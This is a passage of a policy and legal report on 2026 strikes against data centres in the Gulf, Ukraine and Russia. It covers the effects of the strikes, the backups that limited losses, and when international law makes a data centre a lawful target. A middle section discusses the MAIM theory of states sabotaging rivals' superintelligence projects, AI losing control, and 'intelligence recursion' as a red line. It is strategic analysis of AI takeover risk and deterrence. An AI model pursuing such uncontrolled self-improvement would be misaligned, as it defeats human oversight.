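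The Russian ministry is the main source for two October strikes. On 14 October it claimed to have hit a data centre of Ukrsibbank, a Ukrainian bank, during a night of attacks on power stations, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes multiple Ukrainian energy facilities, data center overnight* (2026). The ministry described the night's targets collectively as linked to military infrastructure and as suppliers of electricity to military sites. The second description cannot apply to Ukrsibbank's data centre, because a bank's data centre only consumes electricity.

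On 19 October the ministry listed a Datagroup data centre in Kyiv among its targets, along with alleged stores of missiles and drone parts, according to Xinhua's *1 killed in Russian strikes on Ukrainian data center, military-industrial facilities* (2026). Kyiv's military administration reported one person killed and eight injured in the whole attack, but did not link the casualties to a particular site. The ministry's list is evidence of what Russia aimed at, but not of whether the Datagroup centre was destroyed.

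The effects of these October strikes are hard to separate from those of the wider bombardment. President Zelensky said that at least 600,000 people lost electricity in the attack of 14 October, and at least 550,000 households lost it on 19 October. Kyiv residents without power would have had trouble getting online even if the data centres had not been hit.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

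Ukraine began hitting Russian data centres on 8 October, about two weeks after Russia's first strikes. Its drones started a fire at Yandex's site in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and the data centre stopped working entirely. NetBlocks, an internet monitoring group, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of normal that day. The failure affected the websites of Russian Railways and the mobile operator MegaFon, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Nobody at Sasovo was injured.

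On 9 October a strike disabled several modules of Yandex's data centre in Kaluga. Fire Point, a Ukrainian drone maker, said its drones had carried out the strike and called the 63-megawatt site Yandex's largest. The regional governor reported nine people injured in the city of Kaluga but did not say where. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Yandex's site near Vladimir went completely offline on 11 October.

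It is not certain that Ukraine meant to hit the data centre at Sasovo. The building stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that serves Russian defence firms and is under Western sanctions, and the Ukrainian military did not comment on the strike at the time. On its own, the strike could plausibly have been aimed at the plant, but attacks on two more Yandex sites in the next three days make that much less likely.

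Ukraine then attacked facilities used by other companies. On 14 October it hit a data centre and AI hub in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and on 18 October a data centre in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). The Kyiv Independent describes the Sberbank facility as still under construction, which Fortune does not mention. If it was unfinished, the strike delayed future capacity and probably contributed little to that week's banking outages.

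According to Benson, Ukraine's official explanation is that it struck Yandex in retaliation for Russia's attacks on similar targets. He sees the strikes as part of a longer effort to damage the Russian economy by attacking the infrastructure of its largest businesses. Neither reason depends on what Yandex's machines were doing for the Russian army. Ukraine may have had unpublished intelligence about military use, but it has not publicly given that as a reason for the strikes.

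The outages took down banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and navigation services, along with Yandex's voice assistant and several AI chatbots, Fortune reports. Some arbitration courts, which hear business disputes in Russia, reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions. Yandex's share price fell by more than 3% after the first strike and about 4% after the second, a fairly mild reaction to losing two major sites in two days.

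By 11 November Yandex and the other companies had restored most services, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex had recovered about 97% of the affected cloud customer data and declared the remaining 3% permanently lost. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Most of the experts in Fortune's October report had expected months, if not years.

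The Moscow Times estimates that the sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. The figure comes from its 12 October article, published before the strikes on Sberbank and VKontakte, so it presumably covers only the three Yandex sites.

The Moscow Times and The Kyiv Independent reported on repairs and relocation in November and mentioned no new strikes. This is weak evidence that the exchange has ended, because a hit on a small data centre in Kyiv could easily have gone unnoticed in that month's bombardment.

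### What did the backups save?

Backups worked well when an attack disabled only one site, or when a customer had a copy far away. Datagroup kept running on 25 September because it could switch to other sites. Careem's disruption lasted a night. After the strike on Sasovo, Yandex moved workloads to its other facilities, but warned customers that they might be unable to create new resources there.

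They worked much less well when attacks disabled several sites belonging to the same provider. Yandex had practised for the loss of one data centre, according to Fortune, and then lost all or part of three in four days. That was at least half of its data centres (Fortune counts six and Antoniuk five). Amazon's customers in the Gulf had the same problem if they had relied on the two Emirates zones that failed.

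Storing copies far away mattered more than having many of them, and the law partly determined how far away they could be. Fortune credits Ukraine's copies in allied European countries with limiting the damage from Russian attacks. Russia requires companies to store data at home. The Kyiv Independent reports that since October some Russian companies have begun moving services abroad, while others are looking for foreign data centres just to hold their backups, with Kazakhstan in particular demand. Citing Kommersant, it adds that customers already occupy nearly 90% of the cloud capacity available in Russia. That leaves little domestic capacity for companies that need to run their systems from backups.

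Storing data abroad very likely helped Ukraine, but nobody has separated its effect from Ukraine's other advantages over Russia. Several of the Ukrainian sites were in office buildings and belonged to many different companies, so a typical strike there probably put less computing out of action than a strike on Yandex did. Ukraine had also been under bombardment for more than four years, which gave it far more practice in dealing with attacks.

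Copies of data stored abroad also cannot restore a local internet connection. The households that UTELS served went offline because the strike damaged network equipment in Kyiv. Television channels that broadcast through Cosmonova's data centre had a similar problem until they found another route.

The three providers' losses are hard to compare directly because they disclose different things:

| Provider | What kept working or came back | What stayed lost | What remains undisclosed |
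|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Bahrain | Customers with copies elsewhere resumed work in other regions | All data stored only in this region | How much data, and whose |
| Amazon, Emirates | Some workloads throughout | All data stored only in one of three zones | Final losses in the other two zones |
| Yandex | Most services within about a month | About 3% of affected cloud customer data | Which customers lost data |
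| Datagroup, 25 September | All services, according to the company | No loss reported | Extent of the damage to the building |

Yandex's 3% loss may be smaller than Amazon's, but Amazon has not published a percentage. Even 3% of the data at a large cloud provider can include all the records of many small firms.

### Did the strikes have military effects?

None of the attackers has shown that a strike on a data centre slowed an enemy's operations. The Intercept reported that it was unknown whether the attacks in the Gulf hindered the American, Israeli or allied Gulf militaries. The American air campaign against Iran continued. The absence of evidence is not conclusive, because the Pentagon would have had good reason to keep quiet about losing something important in the Emirates. But US rules on where contractors may keep military data make a serious loss there unlikely.

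In Ukraine, Russia's claim about intelligence data is harder to believe because the ministry did not name a system that stopped working. The documented effects are on households, television viewers and the customers of a cloud service. But Ukrainian forces may have been using some of the same networks, and they would be unlikely to announce an outage during the war.

The best argument that the strikes had a military effect is that they may have slowed Russia's AI development. Yandex has three supercomputers for training AI models, two at Sasovo and one in Vladimir, and Ukraine hit both sites. The Kyiv Independent suggests that the damage could eventually affect military technology, and notes that Russia recently announced plans to give developers data from drone attacks to train models on. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, told Fortune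 that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race".

Russia was already far behind in computing power. Yandex's most powerful machine ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell into the second hundred, partly because sanctions made it hard to update. When Meduza reported the strike on Sasovo, Yandex had not described the condition of the machines there. If they are beyond repair, Russia will struggle to replace them, because its AI industry was short of chips and electricity even before the drone attack. Any harm to Russia's military would appear slowly, as Russian developers train models late or not at all, and would be very hard for outsiders to measure.

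## Would states sabotage a rival's AI data centres outside open war?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres in wars that had already begun. Some strategists expect attacks in peacetime too, because a government might want to disable a rival's most advanced AI project before it gave that rival decisive power. Covert interference is plausible and may already have happened without the public knowing, since neither side would have much reason to announce it. An open attack by the United States or China on the other's data centres is much less likely, because both have nuclear weapons and such an attack would almost certainly violate the UN Charter.

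### The case for expecting sabotage

The argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the standoff they expect mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

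Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled it might quickly develop weapons its rivals couldn't match, and perhaps a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. The size of the lead matters more than who finishes first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say a small lead could grow very fast through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next.

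Rivals would have little reason to trust a promise not to abuse that lead. They would also suffer if the developer lost control of its system, so they have a motive to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they also have the means, because leading models depend on a few very expensive sites and most AI companies have poor security. The paper therefore predicts that states will disable threatening projects, and that a developer who expects this will hold back.

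MIRI's *Refining MAIM* summarises the possible responses as a ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. (David Abecassis wrote the essay. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.) Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether milder measures are enough. Governments already slow each other's AI without damaging anything, most obviously through American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

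Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think the standoff would stay stable on its own. They want governments to discuss which projects they would find intolerable, agree on the steps of the escalation ladder and let rivals verify what each other's data centres are doing. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals think the state is preparing a bid for dominance. States must also be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers.

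Commercial cloud computing makes that last condition hard to meet, because the same chips can train a model one week and run it for customers the next. The advice against heavy protection also looks worse after the losses at Amazon and Yandex, because any bank that rents space in a data centre will want the building to be as hard to disable as possible.

### Can rivals see a dangerous project coming?

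Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would do this, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress can also come in bursts, at a dozen or more companies at once. Closer spying would help, but a government that catches foreign agents inside its best laboratory may conclude that they came to steal the technology.

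Overestimating or underestimating the threat from a rival's AI project could be disastrous. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, and the United States sabotaging the project because it mistakes the purchases for a rush to build superintelligence. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new model design and the United States does nothing until it is too late.

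Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help, is a usable red line. They say the process would need months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. MIRI objects that this line is dangerously close to what it is meant to prevent. AI's share of research also grows gradually, so a developer can keep going without taking a step that clearly justifies an attack.

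The record so far supports MIRI's position. By October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) had written in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of such a feedback loop were arguably visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. But no government has publicly declared that a rival has crossed a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the threshold lies. But a company training its next model may not know that it is approaching another government's limit, whereas someone who attacks a power grid knows that the act is hostile.

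Inspections would solve much of this. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspectors. It could instead threaten to attack something easier to observe, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be plain coercion and much more dangerous.

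### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

If an attack damages a training run, the developer can restart from the last good copy of the model. MIRI's essay cites Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that wrecked Iranian machines for enriching uranium. Even this extraordinary sabotage probably affected only about 11% of the machines within its reach. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects. He never saw the sabotage halt development, though he concedes that the sample is small.

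Dispersed computing would make stopping a project harder still. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers could spread training over many places or move it after an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr says neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But most computing for leading models is still concentrated, and dispersing it would take time and money, so the threat of sabotage alone might slow a project down.

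Yandex is the closest there is to a real test. Most of its services were back about a month after the October strikes, which fits the view that attacks delay more than they prevent. It is weaker evidence about a frontier AI project, because moving a taxi app to another building is far easier than replacing thousands of scarce AI chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that delay is enough. The threat would steer a rival away from the riskiest research and force it to spend money on protection, and its reaction to small attacks would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real but much more modest than a standoff in which nobody dares to try. Expecting sabotage also gives a developer a reason to finish sooner. Mazarr adds that whoever reached superintelligence first might be able to block the other side's attack altogether.

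### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear deterrence worked, to the extent that it did, because each superpower could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. Going first therefore gained nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let p be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of winning that way, D the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and C a cost the attacker pays in either case. The strike is worth making only if pV is greater than (1 − p)D + C, so the prize has to exceed

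V* = (C + (1 − p)D) / p

Suppose D is 100 and C is 1. With a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, a prize worth about 12 is enough to justify the attack. With a 1% chance, the prize would have to be worth 10,000. Submarines and dispersed missiles kept this chance close to zero, which made waiting safe.

In the paper's model of an AI race, both sides have a reason to hurry because waiting isn't safe. If the winner controls its superintelligence, the loser has nothing left to retaliate with, and if the winner doesn't control it, both sides suffer the catastrophe.

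Sabotage is supposed to supply the missing deterrent, but it works by striking first. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ, but reply that Wildeford and Delaney are wrong to judge MAIM as a form of retaliation. They say it is pre-emption and doesn't require the victim to know who attacked, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

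That answers the objection that the analogy is bad, but it loses much of the stability that made the analogy attractive. If sabotage works best early, each government will be tempted to act on weak evidence. Arnold describes the resulting spiral, in which one side expects an attack, decides it can't accept losing its project and attacks first. The state leading the race may be tempted too. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider wars that states might start either to secure the benefits of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to a rival.

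Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming their proposal for dangers that come from the race itself. They are partly right, because governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even if nobody had invented the term MAIM, and talks about red lines would probably make a panicked attack less likely. But adopting pre-emption as a policy would give each side's armed forces a standing reason to prepare attacks, and give the other side good grounds to expect one.

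### How likely is it?

A state may be able to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might reasonably decide against sabotage, accepting the risk of American dominance some years from now rather than an immediate risk of nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over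 Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Russia has less to lose than either superpower from wrecking the race, because it has little hope of winning.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he presents as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by six months or more.

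By his own definitions, the chance of a six-month delay is at least 42%, because the second step already includes that delay. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and Washington also gives way. Both figures will seem high to anyone who weighs nuclear risk as heavily as Rendall and colleagues do, and all three inputs are personal guesses.

Mazarr sees little sign that either government is thinking this way yet. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one side faces defeat. He proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and make their own systems resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. He admits that such promises are easy to make, but resilience helps whether or not the rival keeps its word. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic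 Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over threats.

The United States has no clear public policy on how it would respond to sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a short, deliberately less detailed public warning.

### What the 2026 strikes add

None of the attackers publicly said it aimed to stop frontier AI. Iran cited its targets' support for enemy forces, Russia cited Ukrainian intelligence data, and Ukraine cited retaliation. Iran's threat against OpenAI's unfinished data centre in Abu Dhabi came closest, but Iran made it during a war in which it was threatening many kinds of American technology companies.

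Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres did weaken a taboo. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, September 2025) described physical attacks on data centres as lacking precedent. Ukraine has since hit several in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, without provoking a nuclear response. However, Russia was already at war with Ukraine, so its restraint is a poor guide to how Washington or Beijing would react to an attack in peacetime.

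### The law outside war

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force, but Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. A small use of force can therefore be illegal without entitling the victim to respond with force. The United States rejects that distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

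A missile that destroys a large data centre in peacetime would almost certainly count as an armed attack on the country where the building stands, whoever owns it. If a missile destroyed an American company's data centre in the Emirates, the Emirates would have the clearest right to respond, and could ask the United States for help. Whether the United States could respond with force on its own behalf is disputed.

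Cyber operations are harder to classify. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to a use of force, and that most cyber sabotage would not either. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but no state has said so. Rough asks whether a pre-emptive cyber strike on a Chinese data centre that trains military AI would be an act of war. Under the usual legal approach, that depends on the damage the strike causes, not on what the data centre was training.

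Sabotage below the threshold of open war can still be illegal. International law bans intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself. Many governments hold that damaging computers on another state's territory also violates its sovereignty. According to Lawfare, the United Kingdom doesn't accept sovereignty as a separate rule and relies instead on a broad ban on intervention. Allies could therefore disagree about whether a covert operation was lawful.

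Preventive self-defence is the most contested form of self-defence. Many states accept that a country may act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that may develop later. Grimal and Pollard (2023), who defend some pre-emptive force against threats that are not imminent, call their own position a "highly provocative stance".

Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". The UN Charter doesn't support this claim. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that states may arm themselves as they like unless they have agreed to limits. The best counterargument is that a superintelligent attack might come without warning, so a state that waited for one would act too late. Even so, a state would need evidence that its rival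 meant to attack, and the possibility of the rival losing control of its own system is not such evidence.

The ban on threats is a further problem for MAIM. In 1996 the same court advised that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal. A government that threatens to bomb a data centre because of what someone is training there has a much weaker claim to self-defence than a nuclear power that threatens retaliation.

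A treaty could change the legal position between its members. *Article XII*, a draft clause from If Anyone Builds It for a treaty banning superintelligence, would have members recognise that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. The treaty could not bind countries that stayed out, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Few governments objected when Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. After Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the G7 leaders affirmed its right to defend itself, although many international lawyers considered the attack illegal. The United States then joined the attacks. Political tolerance of such strikes has grown, but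 governments that keep quiet about an attack have not necessarily accepted that it was lawful.

Iran is also a discouraging precedent for a stable standoff. Sabotage, and then air strikes in June 2025, did not settle the dispute, and eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter its attackers.

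The legal comparison with Iran is even weaker. Iran had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors had reported on its compliance for years. No comparable treaty limits the training of AI models, and no inspectors have the authority to check how a rival uses its data centres.

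## When does a data centre become a lawful target?

Once two countries are at war, an attacker may lawfully strike a data centre only if the building helps the enemy's armed forces and hitting it would bring a definite military gain at the time. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software would normally meet this test. A data centre does not meet it just because its owner has a defence contract. None of the governments that bombed data centres in 2026 has publicly shown that a particular building met the test.

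### The definition

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The definition binds states that have joined the treaty, including Russia and Ukraine, and states that have not. The wording leaves much open to dispute, and the ICRC's *The Concept of Military Objective under International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is the latest addition to a large literature on it.

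An object contributes to military action by its nature if it is inherently military, like a warplane or an air-defence system, even while nobody is using it. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer published by Just Security, Michael Schmitt argues that no civilian infrastructure qualifies by nature. Some lawyers think oil installations and main transport routes do, but Schmitt objects that an object's nature is permanent, whereas its military use can end. His objection is especially strong for data centres, because a military customer can sometimes move out in an afternoon. A data centre that an army built into its own command network would be an exception.

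"Location" covers places that matter because of where they are, such as a bridge on the enemy's only supply route. A data centre inside a military base might qualify, according to Moffet and Travers and the Lieber Institute's article on dual-purpose objects. Whether an ordinary commercial site is a lawful target almost always depends on its use (what the building does now) or its purpose (what the enemy intends to do with it).

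The contribution doesn't have to be large. Schmitt gives the example of a power station that supplies a military command post, which contributes effectively even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. By the same reasoning, one rack of servers processing drone video for an army could be enough, however many banks share the building. (The attack may still be illegal if the expected civilian harm is disproportionate.)

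The law is less settled on how close the connection must be. The US Law of War Manual says the contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association, a body of lawyers and scholars, requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Klonowska and Schmitt, who compare the two in Just Security's March analysis of the Amazon strikes, consider the threshold fairly low under either standard and expect the requirement of military advantage to decide more cases.

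That advantage must be concrete and perceptible, though it need not be immediate. Schmitt's primer excludes political, economic and psychological gains, including general pressure on the enemy to give up. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission took a broader view when it ruled on Ethiopia's bombing of an Eritrean power station, writing that few military advantages were more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt objects that this reading makes the word "military" meaningless. He is right, because bombing blocks of flats could also put pressure on a government to end a war.

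The test applies to the circumstances at the time of the attack, so a building becomes civilian again once an army has moved its work out and shows no sign of returning. Computing workloads are much easier to move than ammunition, so an attacker that relies on month-old intelligence about a data centre takes a legal risk as well as a military one.

### Contracts and future use

A company's contract with an army doesn't make all the company's data centres lawful targets, because the contract may not specify which building does the military work. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that a particular object is a lawful target only if it is serving the armed forces or is certain to do so.

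Schmitt likewise says that an attacker must assess each object separately and can't treat a whole sector or network as one target. If an army uses one of four separate buildings on a campus, the other three remain civilian. Costa Rica would go further and assess each computer, cable or router that can be separated from the rest, according to *Military objectives*, a collection of national positions maintained by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. That may be workable for a cyber operation, but hardly for an attack with explosives.

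An attacker doesn't have to wait until the enemy starts using a building for military purposes, but Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will do so. Worst-case assumptions don't meet that standard, and neither does the mere possibility of converting the building.

Schmitt illustrates this with two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, which Ukrainian drones hit in July 2026, killing eight workers. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones. Schmitt writes that they were civilian if they merely stocked ordinary electronics that a drone maker might buy, but military objectives if they regularly supplied parts to military customers.

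Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US military academy at West Point, read "purpose" more broadly in their Lieber Institute article. They argue that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show intended future use. Moffet and Travers give a narrower example, a facility "explicitly contracted to host future military AI". Their views on contracts conflict less than they seem to. A contract that reserves a particular building for an army is good evidence of that building's intended use, but if the army can order computing from whichever site has room, the contract is very poor evidence about any one site.

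The disagreement over technical capability is more serious. Alcala and Nasu suggest that servers whose capabilities suit a military need could qualify as lawful targets before any army uses them. Their example of exceptional computing power is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. But El Capitan already does military work for the government by supporting the American nuclear weapons programme, so it is a poor guide to a commercial data centre that merely has fast chips.

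If capability alone made a data centre a lawful target, every large AI data centre in a country at war would be a candidate, because the chips that train a chatbot can also analyse reconnaissance images. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that data centres are lawful targets, and they accept that a valuable machine may not qualify if the enemy has alternatives. Schmitt's standard is still safer, because an attacker can't meet it just by listing a data centre's equipment.

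The difference matters most for unfinished buildings, such as the OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi that Iran threatened in April. An unfinished data centre has no present use, so under Schmitt's standard Iran would have needed good evidence that an enemy's forces were going to use it.

### Four facilities

A data centre that runs software for choosing an army's targets contributes to military action by its use, and if it fails, the army's next strikes will probably be slower or less accurate. Klonowska and Schmitt think that such a facility evidently qualifies as a lawful target. It would lose that status if the army moved the software elsewhere permanently. The case is harder if the software can restart at another site within seconds, because the attack may then achieve almost nothing.

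The same difficulty arises when a data centre stores copies of an army's intelligence files and the originals are safe in another country. Klonowska and Schmitt say that destroying one copy still brings a definite but limited advantage, and that its small size matters when the attacker assesses proportionality. Alcala and Nasu, in the Lieber Institute article, think the advantage may disappear, in which case the attack is illegal regardless of the civilian harm. UNIDIR, by contrast, says that the attacker must ignore backup arrangements when assessing the advantage.

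Alcala and Nasu read the text better, because a working copy elsewhere is one of the circumstances at the time. On their reading, an army still could not always make its data immune by keeping two copies, because an attacker with a realistic plan to destroy both could count the advantage of the whole operation. Germany, according to CCDCOE, judges the advantage from an attack as a whole. An attacker that can reach only one copy gains much less. Destroying it still leaves the enemy with a smaller margin for the next loss, which is the best argument for Klonowska and Schmitt's view.

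A data centre that holds the civil service's payroll is civilian, even if the enemy government owns it. In a similar example, Klonowska and Schmitt say that a data centre makes no effective contribution if it stores only the personnel records of civilian employees with no role in military capabilities, such as park rangers at the US Army Corps of Engineers. Missed pay would make a government unpopular and might halt work in some of its offices, but neither is a military advantage.

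Data centres of banks that serve the armed forces are harder to classify. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March, according to Georgia Tech, which cites The Jerusalem Post. The United States has long accused the bank of financing Iran's missile programme. The case for calling the building a military objective would be stronger if its machines were processing payments for missile parts than if they only paid soldiers' wages, because soldiers seldom stop fighting when their pay is late. Even payments for parts are only indirectly connected to military action, and an attacker would have to show that interrupting them brought more than a financial gain.

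Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and an army buys it a year later. During training, when no army has shown any interest, military use is speculation, as it is for electronics in a warehouse that an army might one day buy. After the sale, the place where the army runs its copy may be a military objective. The sale alone does not make the building where the model was trained a military objective, because bombing it cannot take the finished model away from the army.

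Klonowska and Schmitt write that a data centre is a lawful target only if it is in current military use or planned for future military use. Having trained a model in the past is not enough. A data centre that has finished training a model differs from a shell factory, which is still making shells. The two are comparable only if engineers at the data centre are still improving the model for military operations, a distinction Kalpouzos drew for The Intercept.

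A harder case is a site training the next version of a model that an army already rents and that millions of other customers also use. The army will probably get the new version, so future military use is fairly certain. But the company would have trained that version anyway, and nobody at the site is working specifically for the army.

If the law requires a proximate nexus, this contribution is probably too remote. Under the looser wording of the American manual, an enemy could reasonably argue that it qualifies, but would still have to show a definite military advantage. Delaying an upgrade by a few months while the army keeps using the current version looks like a weak advantage, unless the new version would give the army a capability it badly needs.

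### When the attacker doesn't know

All four answers depend on facts that an attacker can't see from outside. Article 52(3) of the Protocol therefore requires the attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action.

Governments phrase this rule differently, as CCDCOE records. France and the Czech Republic state the presumption directly. Germany requires a careful assessment before an attacker may conclude that a civilian computer is serving the military, and applies the presumption if substantive doubts remain. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, asks for a careful assessment in cases of doubt, and France expressly declines to follow it on this point. The German and French positions should usually lead to the same decision. A careful assessment without the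 presumption would give an attacker more room, because a commander who was still uncertain afterwards could go ahead.

The law doesn't set a percentage of certainty that an attacker needs. Klonowska and Schmitt treat doubt as a continuum from speculation to certainty. They list factors a commander has to weigh, including the value of the intended effect, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the identification is wrong. At a large cloud site, that harm could include failures at banks and hospitals across a region. An attacker should therefore need better evidence for a cloud site than for an isolated storage shed.

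Armies can exploit the presumption of civilian use, gaining some protection by placing military work among that of civilian customers. But good evidence of military use defeats the presumption, and the defending state has a duty to keep military and civilian work apart where feasible. Weakening the rule would mainly harm the civilian customers, who can't see what else runs in the data centre.

A court would judge a commander on the information available at the time of the attack. In its 2003 judgment in the Galić case, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether it was reasonable, on that information, to believe that the object was contributing to military action. An attack can therefore be lawful because of intelligence the public never sees, which makes it hard for outsiders to reach a firm verdict. But they can check whether a government's stated reason would meet the test if it were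 true.

### Can an economic target qualify?

The United States accepts a wider range of targets than most countries. Its manual extends the definition to objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", which can include industries whose income pays for the war. Oil for export is the standard example. American lawyers also cite the Union army's destruction of cotton in the Civil War, because the Confederacy sold cotton to buy weapons. In 2015 American aircraft began a campaign against the oil business that financed Islamic State.

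The argument has some force, because a state that loses much of its income may have to buy fewer missiles. The manual adds that a target need not provide an immediate battlefield gain or contribute to a specific operation. However, Schmitt rejects the interpretation, and his primer reports that most governments and commentators do too. He argues that the link between revenue and military action is too remote, and that by the same reasoning nearly every productive activity in a country at war would qualify. The advantage is also uncertain, because lost income affects the fighting only through markets, state budgets and procurement decisions.

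Some economic targets are lawful even if the American view is rejected. A refinery that supplies the enemy's army is a military objective for that reason, even if it also earns money from other customers. The dispute is mainly about facilities that support the war only through the money they earn. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* examines this dispute for Russian oil, including oil destined for export or commercial markets.

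The war-sustaining argument is weaker for data centres than for oil. An export terminal earns foreign currency, much of which may go straight to the state. A Yandex data centre supports taxi bookings and internet searches, and the Russian treasury benefits mostly through taxes. If tax revenue were enough, a supermarket warehouse would qualify too. The strongest candidate would be a data centre that handled a government's own oil sales, but even that would be a lawful target only under the American interpretation.

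The United States also has a practical reason to be careful with this theory. American companies dominate the cloud market, so an enemy that adopted the American interpretation could treat much of the world's commercial computing as a lawful target, and those companies would bear the losses.

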